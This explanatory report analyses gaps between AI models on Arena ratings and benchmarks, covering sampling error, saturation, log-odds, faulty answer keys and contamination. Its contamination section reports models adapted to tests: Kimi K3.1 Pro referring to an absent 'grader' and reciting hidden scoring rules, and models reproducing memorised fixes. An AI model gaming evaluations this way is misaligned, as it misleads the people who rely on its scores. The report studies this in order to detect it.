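Stanford HAI writes that DeepSeek "briefly matched and surpassed" the top US systems by February 2025. It gives ratings for that month of 1,400 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1,405 for OpenAI's o1. "Matched" is a fair description of a 5-point gap, which takes thousands of votes to detect, but "surpassed" is not. The ratings also do not support Stanford HAI's claim that US and Chinese models have traded places at the top. The description of the Arena chart on the web page for Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) reads "U.S. models lead throughout", so the claim may refer to other rankings or to brief changes that the chart does not show.

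The chapter's highlights state that four companies are within 25 points, then list six in the next sentence, adding Alibaba (1,449) and DeepSeek (1,424). Alibaba was 54 points behind Anthropic and DeepSeek was 79 behind, a gap that corresponds to a 61% win rate for Anthropic's model. The United Nations University's summary, *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*, incorrectly puts all six within 25 points. The list also omits two Chinese developers rated above Alibaba: ByteDance, whose Dola-Seed had 1,464, and Z.ai, whose GLM-5 had 1,454. Elsewhere, the chapter identifies Dola-Seed as the top Chinese model and GLM-5 as the top open-weight model.

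Stanford HAI says that six of the top ten Arena models are closed, and The Next Web repeats the figure. But the chapter's chart of the 15 highest-rated text models contains only closed ones: five from Anthropic, four from Google, three from xAI, two from OpenAI and one from ByteDance. The count of six may refer to developers, or to a leaderboard from another date. The top 15 models span only about 46 points because many of them are versions of the same few models and only one is Chinese.

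On that chart, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that reasons before answering leads with a rating of about 1,510, not 1,503. Using the higher rating would widen the US–China gap from 39 points to about 46 and raise the expected win rate by one percentage point.

For February 2025, the 2025 edition shows the US ahead by 23 points (1,385 to 1,362), while the 2026 edition shows it ahead by 5 (1,405 to 1,400). The leading developer also differs, with Google first in the earlier edition and OpenAI first in the later one. Different style settings are a likely reason. In July 2025 Arena also changed how it weights votes, and in January 2026 it changed how it filters them, although it says the filtering change barely affected the rankings. The 18-point difference between the editions is nearly half of the 39-point gap, so a trend line should use ratings from only one edition.

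### What holds after these corrections

In the same chapter, Stanford HAI warns that models saturate new tests within months, that many questions in popular benchmarks are invalid, and that a high place on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site. It adds that voters' preferences may not align with correctness, and recommends treating Arena as a complement to other tests. It also prints the ratings that readers need to check its percentages. News reports rarely include these warnings and tend to repeat the percentage and the phrase "effectively closed".

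The gap has also narrowed since 2023, whatever the scale's zero point or unit. In May 2023 the top US model, GPT-4, had more than 1,300 points and the top Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, so GPT-4 would have won at least 85% of votes between them. By March 2026 the top US model's expected win rate against the top Chinese model was 55.6%. Adding the same number to every score changes neither gap, and multiplying every score by the same number multiplies both gaps equally, so the 2026 gap is less than 13% of the 2023 gap on any such scale.

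The May 2023 starting point probably exaggerates the change. Arena had just opened, and its top Chinese model was ChatGLM-6B, which has only six billion parameters and may not have been China's best. But a later start leads to the same conclusion. The 2025 edition gives a gap of 9.26% for January 2024, which corresponds to a little over 100 points, or a win rate of about 65%. In both editions' figures, all of the net narrowing had happened by February 2025, and the gap had widened by March 2026.

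## How to read a gap in test scores, and how saturation hides one

A benchmark score has a real zero, unlike an Arena rating, but it also has a maximum. Two models that solve nearly every problem on a test will score nearly the same, however much their abilities differ. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied on one of CAISI's mathematics tests but were 34 percentage points apart on its software test PortBench. The first step in reading gaps like these is to rule out chance.

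### How much of a gap can be luck

A test is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and another sample would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For a model that solves a share p of n questions, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% confidence interval reaches about two standard errors to either side of the score.

The two papers that the American mathematics competition AIME sets each year have 30 questions in total, so when they are scored together as a percentage, each question is worth 3.3 points. A model that answers 27 correctly scores 90%, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/30), or 5.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of 90 ± 11. The same score on 500 questions would have an interval of 90 ± 2.6, and on 2,500 questions it would be 90 ± 1.2.

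The gap between two models is less certain than either score. Suppose model A answers 28 of the 30 questions correctly and model B answers 26. A leads by 6.7 points, and the standard errors are 4.6 points for A's score and 6.2 for B's. If each model had taken its own set of 30 questions, the standard error of the gap would be √(4.6² + 6.2²), or 7.7 points. The lead would be 7 ± 15 points, so B could still be the better model.

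Models usually answer the same questions, which allows a more precise comparison. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, and this shared bad luck disappears in the subtraction. Only the questions on which the models differ affect the gap. If A alone solves b questions and B alone solves c, the standard error of the gap is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If A solved everything that B solved and two more questions, b is 2, c is 0, and the standard error falls from 7.7 points to 4.6. Two questions are still very weak evidence, because if the models were equally good, both questions would go to the same model half the time. If B solves nothing that A misses, A needs six extra questions before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Six questions out of 30 are 20 points, so a single run of this test cannot establish a lead smaller than that.

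The same method helps with larger tests. The full SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so CAISI's scores of 81% for GPT-5.5 and 74% for DeepSeek V4 Pro would mean 405 and 370 tasks solved. Treating these as separate samples gives a gap of 7 ± 5.2 points. If both models solved the same 350 tasks, GPT-5.5 alone solved another 55 and DeepSeek alone another 20, the gap would be 7 ± 3.3 points. Separate samples would need more than twice as many tasks to reach that precision. A reader who has only the two averages should use the wider margin.

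Some published comparisons test models on different questions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, lists Claude Mythos 5.2 at 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test. According to a footnote, each laboratory's scores come from different tasks, so part of the 15-point gap may be due to differences between the tasks.

Testers often run each question several times and average the results. This reduces the effect of luck from a model's answers varying between attempts, but not from the choice of questions.

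### Two models on nine tests

CAISI's results for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much a gap can depend on the test. Both models ran at their highest effort settings.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
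| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract visual puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 |
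| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |

Three gaps are above 30 points and the other six are 7 or less. Sampling error cannot explain a split this wide. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 challenges, so the margin of error on its 39-point gap is about 8 points. The true margin is somewhat wider because CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the challenges.

The two large models' tie in mathematics is weak evidence that they are equally capable, because even a small model scored almost as high as the leader. On PUMaC, GPT-5.4 mini scored 93% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95%. All four models were within 3 points of each other on that test, but 511 points separate the highest from the lowest on CAISI's combined index.

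Score gaps shrink near the top of the scale even when no model has seen the test questions. On public tests, contamination, where a model saw the questions in training, could also explain small gaps.

### Why a fixed difference in ability shrinks at both ends

An easy arithmetic test would not separate two professional mathematicians, because both would get full marks, and a test of unsolved problems might not separate them either, because both might score zero. The difference between them shows best on problems that one can usually solve and the other usually cannot.

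The statistical model behind CAISI's index expresses this idea as a curve. It assigns each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty. Plotted against ability, the chance of success is an S-shaped curve, almost flat near 0%, steep around 50% and almost flat again near 100%. On a chess-like scale, the same formula gives Arena's win rates if the difference between two models' ratings replaces ability minus difficulty.

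The table shows how GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro on the index would appear on tests of different difficulty, if all the tasks in each test were equally hard.

| Difficulty of the test | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely hard | 0.4% | 5.0% | 4.6 |
| Hard | 5.0% | 42.6% | 37.6 |
| Middling | 21.0% | 79.0% | 58.0 |
| Fairly easy | 50.0% | 93.4% | 43.4 |
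| Easy | 80.0% | 98.3% | 18.3 |
| Very easy | 95.0% | 99.6% | 4.6 |

(The chess formula multiplies the odds of success by 3.16 for every 200 points, whereas CAISI gives the factor as three, probably after rounding. With a factor of exactly three, the largest gap in the table would be 56 points.)

Score gaps shrink near the top of a test because of saturation and near the bottom because of a floor effect. Both can mislead people about trends. If two models improve equally fast, the gap between them on a fixed test first widens as the stronger one leaves the floor, then narrows as it approaches the ceiling. A journalist who looks only at the later period will report that the weaker model is catching up, even though the difference in ability hasn't changed.

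### Log-odds as a fairer unit

An analyst can correct for this shrinkage by comparing odds instead of percentages. The odds of success are the share of tasks solved divided by the share not solved, so 90% is odds of 9 to 1 and 96% is 24 to 1. Plotting the logarithm of the odds, called log-odds, turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line, so a given difference in ability produces the same difference in log-odds everywhere on the scale.

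In practice, dividing one model's odds by the other's is enough. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.5's odds of success were 24 to 1 and DeepSeek's were 9 to 1, a ratio of 2.7. Multiplying the base-10 logarithm of this ratio by 400 gives the gap in rating points.

| Benchmark | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of the odds | Rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39 | 5.2 | 286 |
| PortBench | 34 | 4.5 | 262 |
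| ARC-AGI-2 | 33 | 4.4 | 258 |
| SMT 2025 | 3 | 4.1 | 246 |
| GPQA Diamond | 6 | 2.7 | 170 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 1.5 | 70 |
| FrontierScience | 5 | 1.3 | 48 |

The gaps rank very differently in rating points than in percentage points. The gap on GPQA Diamond is smaller than the one on SWE-bench Verified in percentage points but more than twice as large in rating points. The gap on SMT 2025 is only 3 percentage points, but in rating points it is almost as large as the 33-percentage-point gap on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek failed four times as many of the SMT problems as GPT-5.5 did (4% against 1%), which is easy to miss when comparing scores of 96% and 99%.

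Near the ceiling, though, log-odds are very sensitive to small errors. The published SMT scores of 99% and 96% are rounded, so the unrounded scores could put the gap anywhere from about 150 to 390 points. A mathematics contest also has few questions, which adds far more uncertainty than the rounding. A score of 100%, like GPT-5.5's on OTIS-AIME-2025, has infinite odds and gives no usable gap. So log-odds show that a small gap near the ceiling could be a large difference in ability, but they can't make up for information missing from the test results.

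Log-odds also don't explain two of the small gaps. On SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience, both models scored between 74% and 81%, where the curve is still fairly steep, yet the gap is small in both percentage points and log-odds. The two models may really be closer in those skills. Or the tests may contain many tasks that both models solve easily and some that neither can solve, which leaves few tasks to separate them.

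A mixture of difficulties also helps explain why no row reaches the overall index's 460 points. Suppose a test has equal numbers of the very easy, middling and extremely hard tasks from the earlier table. The stronger model would average 61% and the weaker one 39%, which converts to a gap of 158 points, even though the true gap is 460 on every task. Converting averages therefore tends to understate a difference in ability. CAISI avoids this by fitting its index to results on individual tasks.

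### When a test counts as saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its results can no longer reliably distinguish the best models and those models are close to the highest score anyone seems able to reach. This definition is more useful for judging who leads than the common one, since people often call a test saturated when models reach human scores or pass 90%. If the best models are indistinguishable at a low score, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, because better models may still score differently on it.

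Their saturation index compares the best score with the fifth-best. They divide the difference by its standard error to get R, then calculate e^(−R²). The result is near 1 when the difference is small compared with the error and near 0 when it is large. They label values from 0.7 to 0.9 "high" and anything above that "very high". They use the square root of the number of questions, n, instead of n itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results.

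That choice matters a great deal for a single test. ARC Prize's *Results*, the official score table for the ARC puzzles, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, the highest score recorded between early October and 20 November 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon at 91.3%, the fifth-highest. The semi-private set has 120 tasks. The saturation index is 0.83 (high) if calculated with the square root of 120, but 0.13 (low) if calculated with all 120 tasks. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same switch across their whole collection, only 18% of the benchmarks kept their label, although the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed.

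They applied the index to 60 widely used text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that 14 of the 29 had very high saturation. It puts the saturation rate at 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. New tests therefore offer limited protection against saturation. Keeping the questions private also made little difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

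ARC-AGI-2 shows how quickly a test can stop distinguishing the best models. In CAISI's May evaluation, it was one of the three tests that clearly separated GPT-5.5 from DeepSeek V4 Pro. By November, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about two points of each other on it, a difference of two or three tasks. It still separates those models from weaker ones, so whether it is saturated depends on which models you compare.

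### Faulty questions lower the ceiling

The highest score a model can honestly reach is often below 100%, because some answer keys are wrong and a model that answers those questions correctly gets no credit. If 3% of the keys on GPQA Diamond were wrong, for instance, the ceiling would be 97%. GPT-5.5's 96% would mean it missed one of every 97 valid questions, and DeepSeek's 90% would mean it missed seven. The ratio of their odds would be 7.5 instead of 2.7.

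Real error rates can be much higher than 3%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, closely reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. That implies a maximum score of about 84% on questions of this kind.

In Anthropic's November table, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%, both with tools. If the 84% ceiling applied to the whole test, Fable 5.2 would have solved 88% of the valid questions and Astra 68%. The gap would grow from 17 to 20 points and the odds ratio from 2.2 to 3.5. The physics questions may not be typical of the other subjects, so these figures are only illustrative. A model that scores well above a test's ceiling has probably learned some of the wrong answers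 in the answer key, which is a warning sign of contamination.

The most widely repeated figure on faulty questions is wrong. Stanford HAI writes in the 2026 AI Index that 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, are invalid, and mentions "error rates up to 42%" in its highlights. Its source is *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* by Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), who developed a way to find suspicious questions by looking for those that strong models fail unusually often compared with weak ones. Experts then checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks.

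"Precision@50", the axis label on Stanford HAI's chart, means the share of the 50 flagged questions that turned out to be faulty, not the share of the whole test. The 42 is a count, not a percentage. One question in 50 is 2%, so every percentage should be even, but the chart also shows 9%, 23% and 31%. Truong and colleagues explain under their own chart that the numbers beside the bars are counts, and Stanford AI Lab's summary of the research describes them the same way. The experts therefore found faults in 42 of the 50 flagged GSM8K questions, or 84%, the highest precision in the paper. Stanford (2025) quotes Truong as saying that more than eight in ten flagged questions had demonstrable flaws.

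The share of faulty questions in all of GSM8K is much lower, at least by the usual definition. An earlier audit marked 88 of 997 questions as ambiguous or wrongly keyed, and the expert working with Truong and colleagues found 16 more, bringing the total to about 10% of the test. A broader definition also counts questions where the scoring program rejects a correct answer, such as "$7.00" instead of "7". By that definition, about 30 of the first 100 questions were faulty, 28 because of the scoring program and two because of the question or answer key.

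Scoring faults can change how models rank as well as lower the highest achievable score, because they affect some models more than others. According to Truong and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before corrections and second from the top afterwards. A model that habitually writes prices with two decimal places can lose many points even when its math is correct.

Errors in the answer key also hide real failures. If 5% of a test is faulty, a score of 95% could come from a perfect model or from one that still makes simple mistakes. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised questions from 15 popular benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguity. The best models of the time still failed on some elementary word problems, and the faulty questions had hidden those failures.

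### Gaps that reopen on harder tests

When a saturated test has narrowed the gap between models, the gap can widen again when the same models take a harder test. The three generations of ARC tests are a good example, because ARC Prize lists the same models on all of them. The first two use visual puzzles, and the third uses small games whose rules a model has to discover by playing.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
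|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

GPT-6.2 leads DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 4 percentage points on the first test, 18 on the second and 94 on the third. Anyone who looked only at ARC-AGI-1 would have called the two nearly equal. (V4.1 Flash is not necessarily DeepSeek's strongest model, so these figures don't measure the company's full distance from the leader.)

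The third test also has a floor effect. Inkling 2 Small, from the US company Thinking Machines, leads Meta's Muse Spark Open by 24 points on ARC-AGI-2 but by only 2 on ARC-AGI-3, where both fail at almost everything. ARC-AGI-3 scores separate these models into two groups but are of little use for ranking the models within either group.

The 94-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 is too large to come from a steeper part of the same curve. GPT-6.2's lead on ARC-AGI-2 converts to about 320 rating points, and under the S-shaped curve a lead of that size produces a gap of at most 43 percentage points. ARC-AGI-3 must therefore also depend on some other ability or specific preparation that the leading models have and the others lack. A harder test can reveal a hidden gap, but it can also measure something different, in which case its result does not correct the earlier one.

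The top score on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, has risen from near zero to near the middle of the scale. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%, so no agent could lead another by more than 2.5 percentage points. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, which correspond to 99, 51 and 50 successes on the test's 240 projects.

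Fable 5.2 leads Astra by 20 ± 8 points, which is too much to be luck, whereas Opus 5.5 and Astra are one project apart. Fable's odds of success are 2.7 times Astra's, and GPT-5.5's odds on GPQA Diamond are also 2.7 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. A 20-point gap in the middle of one scale therefore represents the same odds ratio as a 6-point gap near the top of another.

One of the two models near 21%, Opus 5.5, is also Anthropic's, and the table has no Remote Labor Index score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The table therefore shows a clear lead over OpenAI's model but not over the whole field. Not every unsaturated test shows a wide gap. On FrontierSWE v2, a programming test in the same table, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% and Astra 65.5%. Both scores are far from the ceiling, so the narrower gap reflects closer performance on that work, not saturation.

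### Gaps that reopen under stricter scoring

A tester can also widen a saturated gap by keeping the questions easy but requiring several correct answers in a row. A model that answers correctly 98% of the time will give four correct answers in a row 92% of the time, if its errors are independent. For a model at 96%, the figure is 85%. The gap grows from 2 points to 7 with the same models and questions.

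*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to 544 tasks that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The tasks form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, tested 18 models.

On a single attempt, the best five models scored between 96% and 98%, a range of 2 points. When models had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants, the best five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, a range of about 12 points, with an average of 86%. When they had several attempts and needed only one success, all five scored 100%. The same models on the same tasks can therefore look identical or clearly different, depending on what counts as a success.

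Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%. With 136 families, its lead over the fifth-placed model is about 12 ± 8 points, which is enough to separate first place from fifth but probably not first from second.

The choice of tasks may also have affected the models' ranking. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five older models failed it at least once in four attempts. Two of those models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Questions that are difficult for Google's and Anthropic's models therefore had more chances to enter the test, which could favour OpenAI if newer models share their predecessors' weaknesses. Because 73% of the wrong answers concerned visual perception, the result measures how reliably models interpret pictures more than how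 reliably they handle text.

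## How to tell whether contamination has changed a gap

Contamination means that a model's training data included a test's questions or answers. It distorts a comparison between two models when it helps one more than the other. An analyst can check for this distortion by comparing the models again on questions that could not have been in either one's training data.

### How test material affects training

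A public test can influence a model in four ways:

- Developers train models on huge amounts of text and code from the web, which includes many tests and their answers.
- The web also contains paraphrases of test questions, which slip past filters that look for exact copies.
- Some developers generate practice questions that imitate a well-known test.
- Developers often compare many versions of a model and keep the one with the best test scores.

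Strictly, only copies and paraphrases of test questions are contamination, and they let a model memorise answers. Imitation questions and selection by score lead to narrow practice, in which a model adapts to a test without seeing its questions. Qin, Xie and colleagues call the use of leaked test questions "benchleaking" and narrow practice "benchmaxxing" (*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, 2026).

A memorised answer is useless once the question changes, while narrow practice gives a model a real skill that may not extend to other work. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes a possible case of narrow practice. Kimi K3's coding scores were close to those of the best US models, but on nearly all of LatchBio's biology tests it performed about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's reasoning also kept referring to a "grader" even when there was none, which is stronger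 evidence of such practice than the weaker biology results alone.

### When contamination changes a gap

Suppose model A can solve 80 of a test's 100 questions and model B can solve 70. Each also gets credit for any question whose answer it has memorised, and the memorised questions are as hard as the rest.

| What the models memorised | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 70 | 10 |
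| 20 answers each | 84 | 76 | 8 |
| 40 answers, B only | 80 | 82 | −2 |
| 40 answers, A only | 88 | 70 | 18 |

Equal contamination raises both scores and keeps A ahead. A's lead shrinks slightly because B had more failures to correct, but B still fails 1.5 times as many questions as A. Unequal contamination can reverse the order or nearly double A's lead. It can inflate the leader's score as easily as the follower's, so finding contamination in one model does not show which way the gap is wrong.

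Xiao and Cheng (2026) measured how often contamination affects some models more than others in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They gave 47 public models 3,691 questions from four well-known tests, along with paraphrases of the same questions. A model that has memorised the original wording should do worse on the paraphrase. The models' rankings on the two versions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only 3 of 188 model-test pairs showed unequal contamination on both this check and a second one with newly generated questions.

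The method can detect contamination. Xiao and Cheng also applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and one fell 17 places on the school mathematics test GSM8K.

The result is less reassuring for frontier models with close scores. The 47 models date from about 2024 and vary widely in strength, so their overall order is hard to change. In a simulation, contamination had to give some models an advantage of about 16 percentage points before the ranking changed much. A much smaller advantage could reverse the order of two leading models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were only a few points apart on most of CAISI's tests. Xiao and Cheng acknowledge that a developer could also evade the check by training on paraphrases.

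Qin and colleagues found a clear case of unequal contamination in November 2026. They examined four Chinese base models (models that have completed only the first stage of training). After each model answered a test question, the researchers let it continue writing. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, giving no credit for any question that had leaked in this way.

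| Base model | Developer | Original average | With no credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first to last. It had reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including a spelling mistake, and 80% of GSM8K.

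The adjusted scores are too low to serve as a corrected ranking, because ERNIE could probably have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. Its GSM8K score fell from 91% to 17%, but those 17 points came from the 20% of questions with no detected leak, of which it solved about 86%. Some of those questions may have leaked undetected, so ERNIE's true ability lies somewhere between the two scores. Its original first place is unreliable, but the adjusted scores don't establish that it belongs in last place.

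### Newly written questions

The most direct check is to write new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote 1,205 new problems without help from AI, matching the originals in the number of steps and the size of the answers. When other people tried to pick the new problem out of a set of five, they succeeded 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes, so any drop in a model's score was unlikely to come from harder questions.

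The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on the new problems, and most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. The frontier models of the time showed little or no drop. GSM8K scores had therefore made some followers look closer to the leaders than they were. One likely reason the frontier models were less affected is that a model that can already solve nearly every problem gains little from memorising answers. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of the effect, and Mistral is unlikely to have removed the test from that model's training data alone.

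Memorising was probably not the only cause of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the worst-affected models showed little sign of having been trained on the questions themselves, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that its synthetic training data had passed on information about the solutions. Testing on new questions can show that a score is inflated without showing why.

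New questions can also fail to reveal narrow practice, because a model that has practised a test's style will do well on them too. Changing what the tasks require is a stricter check. Qin and colleagues repeated an experiment called MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi's lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5, a change well within the margin of error for 89 tasks. Both scores may also have fallen partly because the altered tasks are harder.

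### Competitions held after training

Mathematics contests provide new questions every year. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models within hours or days of each contest, before developers could train on the problems. It also compared models' scores on AIME 2025 with their scores on AIME 2024, which had been online for a year. It used human contestants' results to allow for differences in difficulty, since a model that matches the top 10% of contestants one year should do about the same the next.

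Many models scored 10–20% higher on the 2024 contest than this comparison predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40% higher. That difference between models is large enough to reverse many rankings. On HMMT, a less famous contest, scores exceeded the predictions by much less.

Even new contests can contain problems similar to ones already online. Eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems did, though most of these were easy. New contests also stay useful only briefly. By May 2026, the project's next paper, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), reported that leading models had saturated the easier contests, and the team had added questions taken from new research papers.

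A contest is a clean test only for models trained before it took place. CAISI's three mathematics tests use problems from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both came out in 2026, so the problems could have been in either model's training data.

### Held-out tests

A held-out test keeps its questions from developers and the public, so they don't have to be newer than a model's training data. CAISI used two such tests in its May evaluation, PortBench and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, though a few outside organisations may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 set.

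Hiding only a benchmark's scoring rules may not prevent contamination. Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, checks models' work against rules they aren't shown. Qin and colleagues found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. In a music task, the instructions gave no vocal ranges, but when asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden check required. A model is unlikely to guess four exact ranges. The task totals are approximate because an AI judge did the counting.

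### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from public software projects and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. It blamed faulty tasks and contamination in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the faulty tasks had tests that required a detail the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply this detail, so contamination helps most on tasks that are otherwise nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as nearly impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description omitted, and correctly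 recalled roughly when the developers had introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, using up to 15 turns to draw out memorized material. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced original fixes or exact wording from some tasks. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google, but it reported the same problem in its own model.

The audit is strong evidence that scores on this test are inflated. It is much weaker evidence about the gaps between models, because OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorized and did not include a Chinese model. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It found fewer and milder cases of contamination on that test, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word.

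### Why two coding tests disagree about DeepSeek

In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by a little on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and by a lot on PortBench, which is held out. Contamination is an obvious possible explanation. Comparing the gaps in log-odds removes the effect of the S-shaped curve. With natural logarithms, a gap of 1 means the odds differ by a factor of about 2.7.

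GPT-5.5's odds of success on SWE-bench Verified are 1.5 times DeepSeek's, a gap of 0.4 log-odds. On PortBench they are 4.5 times DeepSeek's, a gap of 1.5 log-odds. If both tests measured one ability with equally difficult tasks, the two gaps would be the same. They differ by 1.1 ± 0.6, so neither saturation nor chance is enough to explain the difference.

Contamination would have to be very large to explain the difference between the two gaps on its own. If GPT-5.5's 81% on SWE-bench Verified were uncontaminated and the true gap were 1.5 on both tests, DeepSeek's uncontaminated score there would be about 48%. To reach its actual 73.6%, it would need to have memorised repairs for about half the tasks. One study found leaks on this scale in ERNIE, but few in DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which is from the same family as V4 Pro. This is only indirect evidence, because the study did not cover SWE-bench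 Verified or later stages of training.

Other models' results also count against a problem specific to DeepSeek. The table combines the scores from CAISI's May and July evaluations.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 0.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% | 1.3 |
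| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 1.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 1.5 |

GPT-5.5 is the unusual model, because it does almost as well on PortBench as on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek's score falls about as much as those of two American models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 0.5 log-odds on SWE-bench Verified and trails it by 0.8 on PortBench. This swing of 1.3 between two US models is larger than the swing between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek.

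Public tests can also show large gaps. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 1.6 log-odds on CTF-Archive-Diamond, CAISI's public set of hacking challenges.

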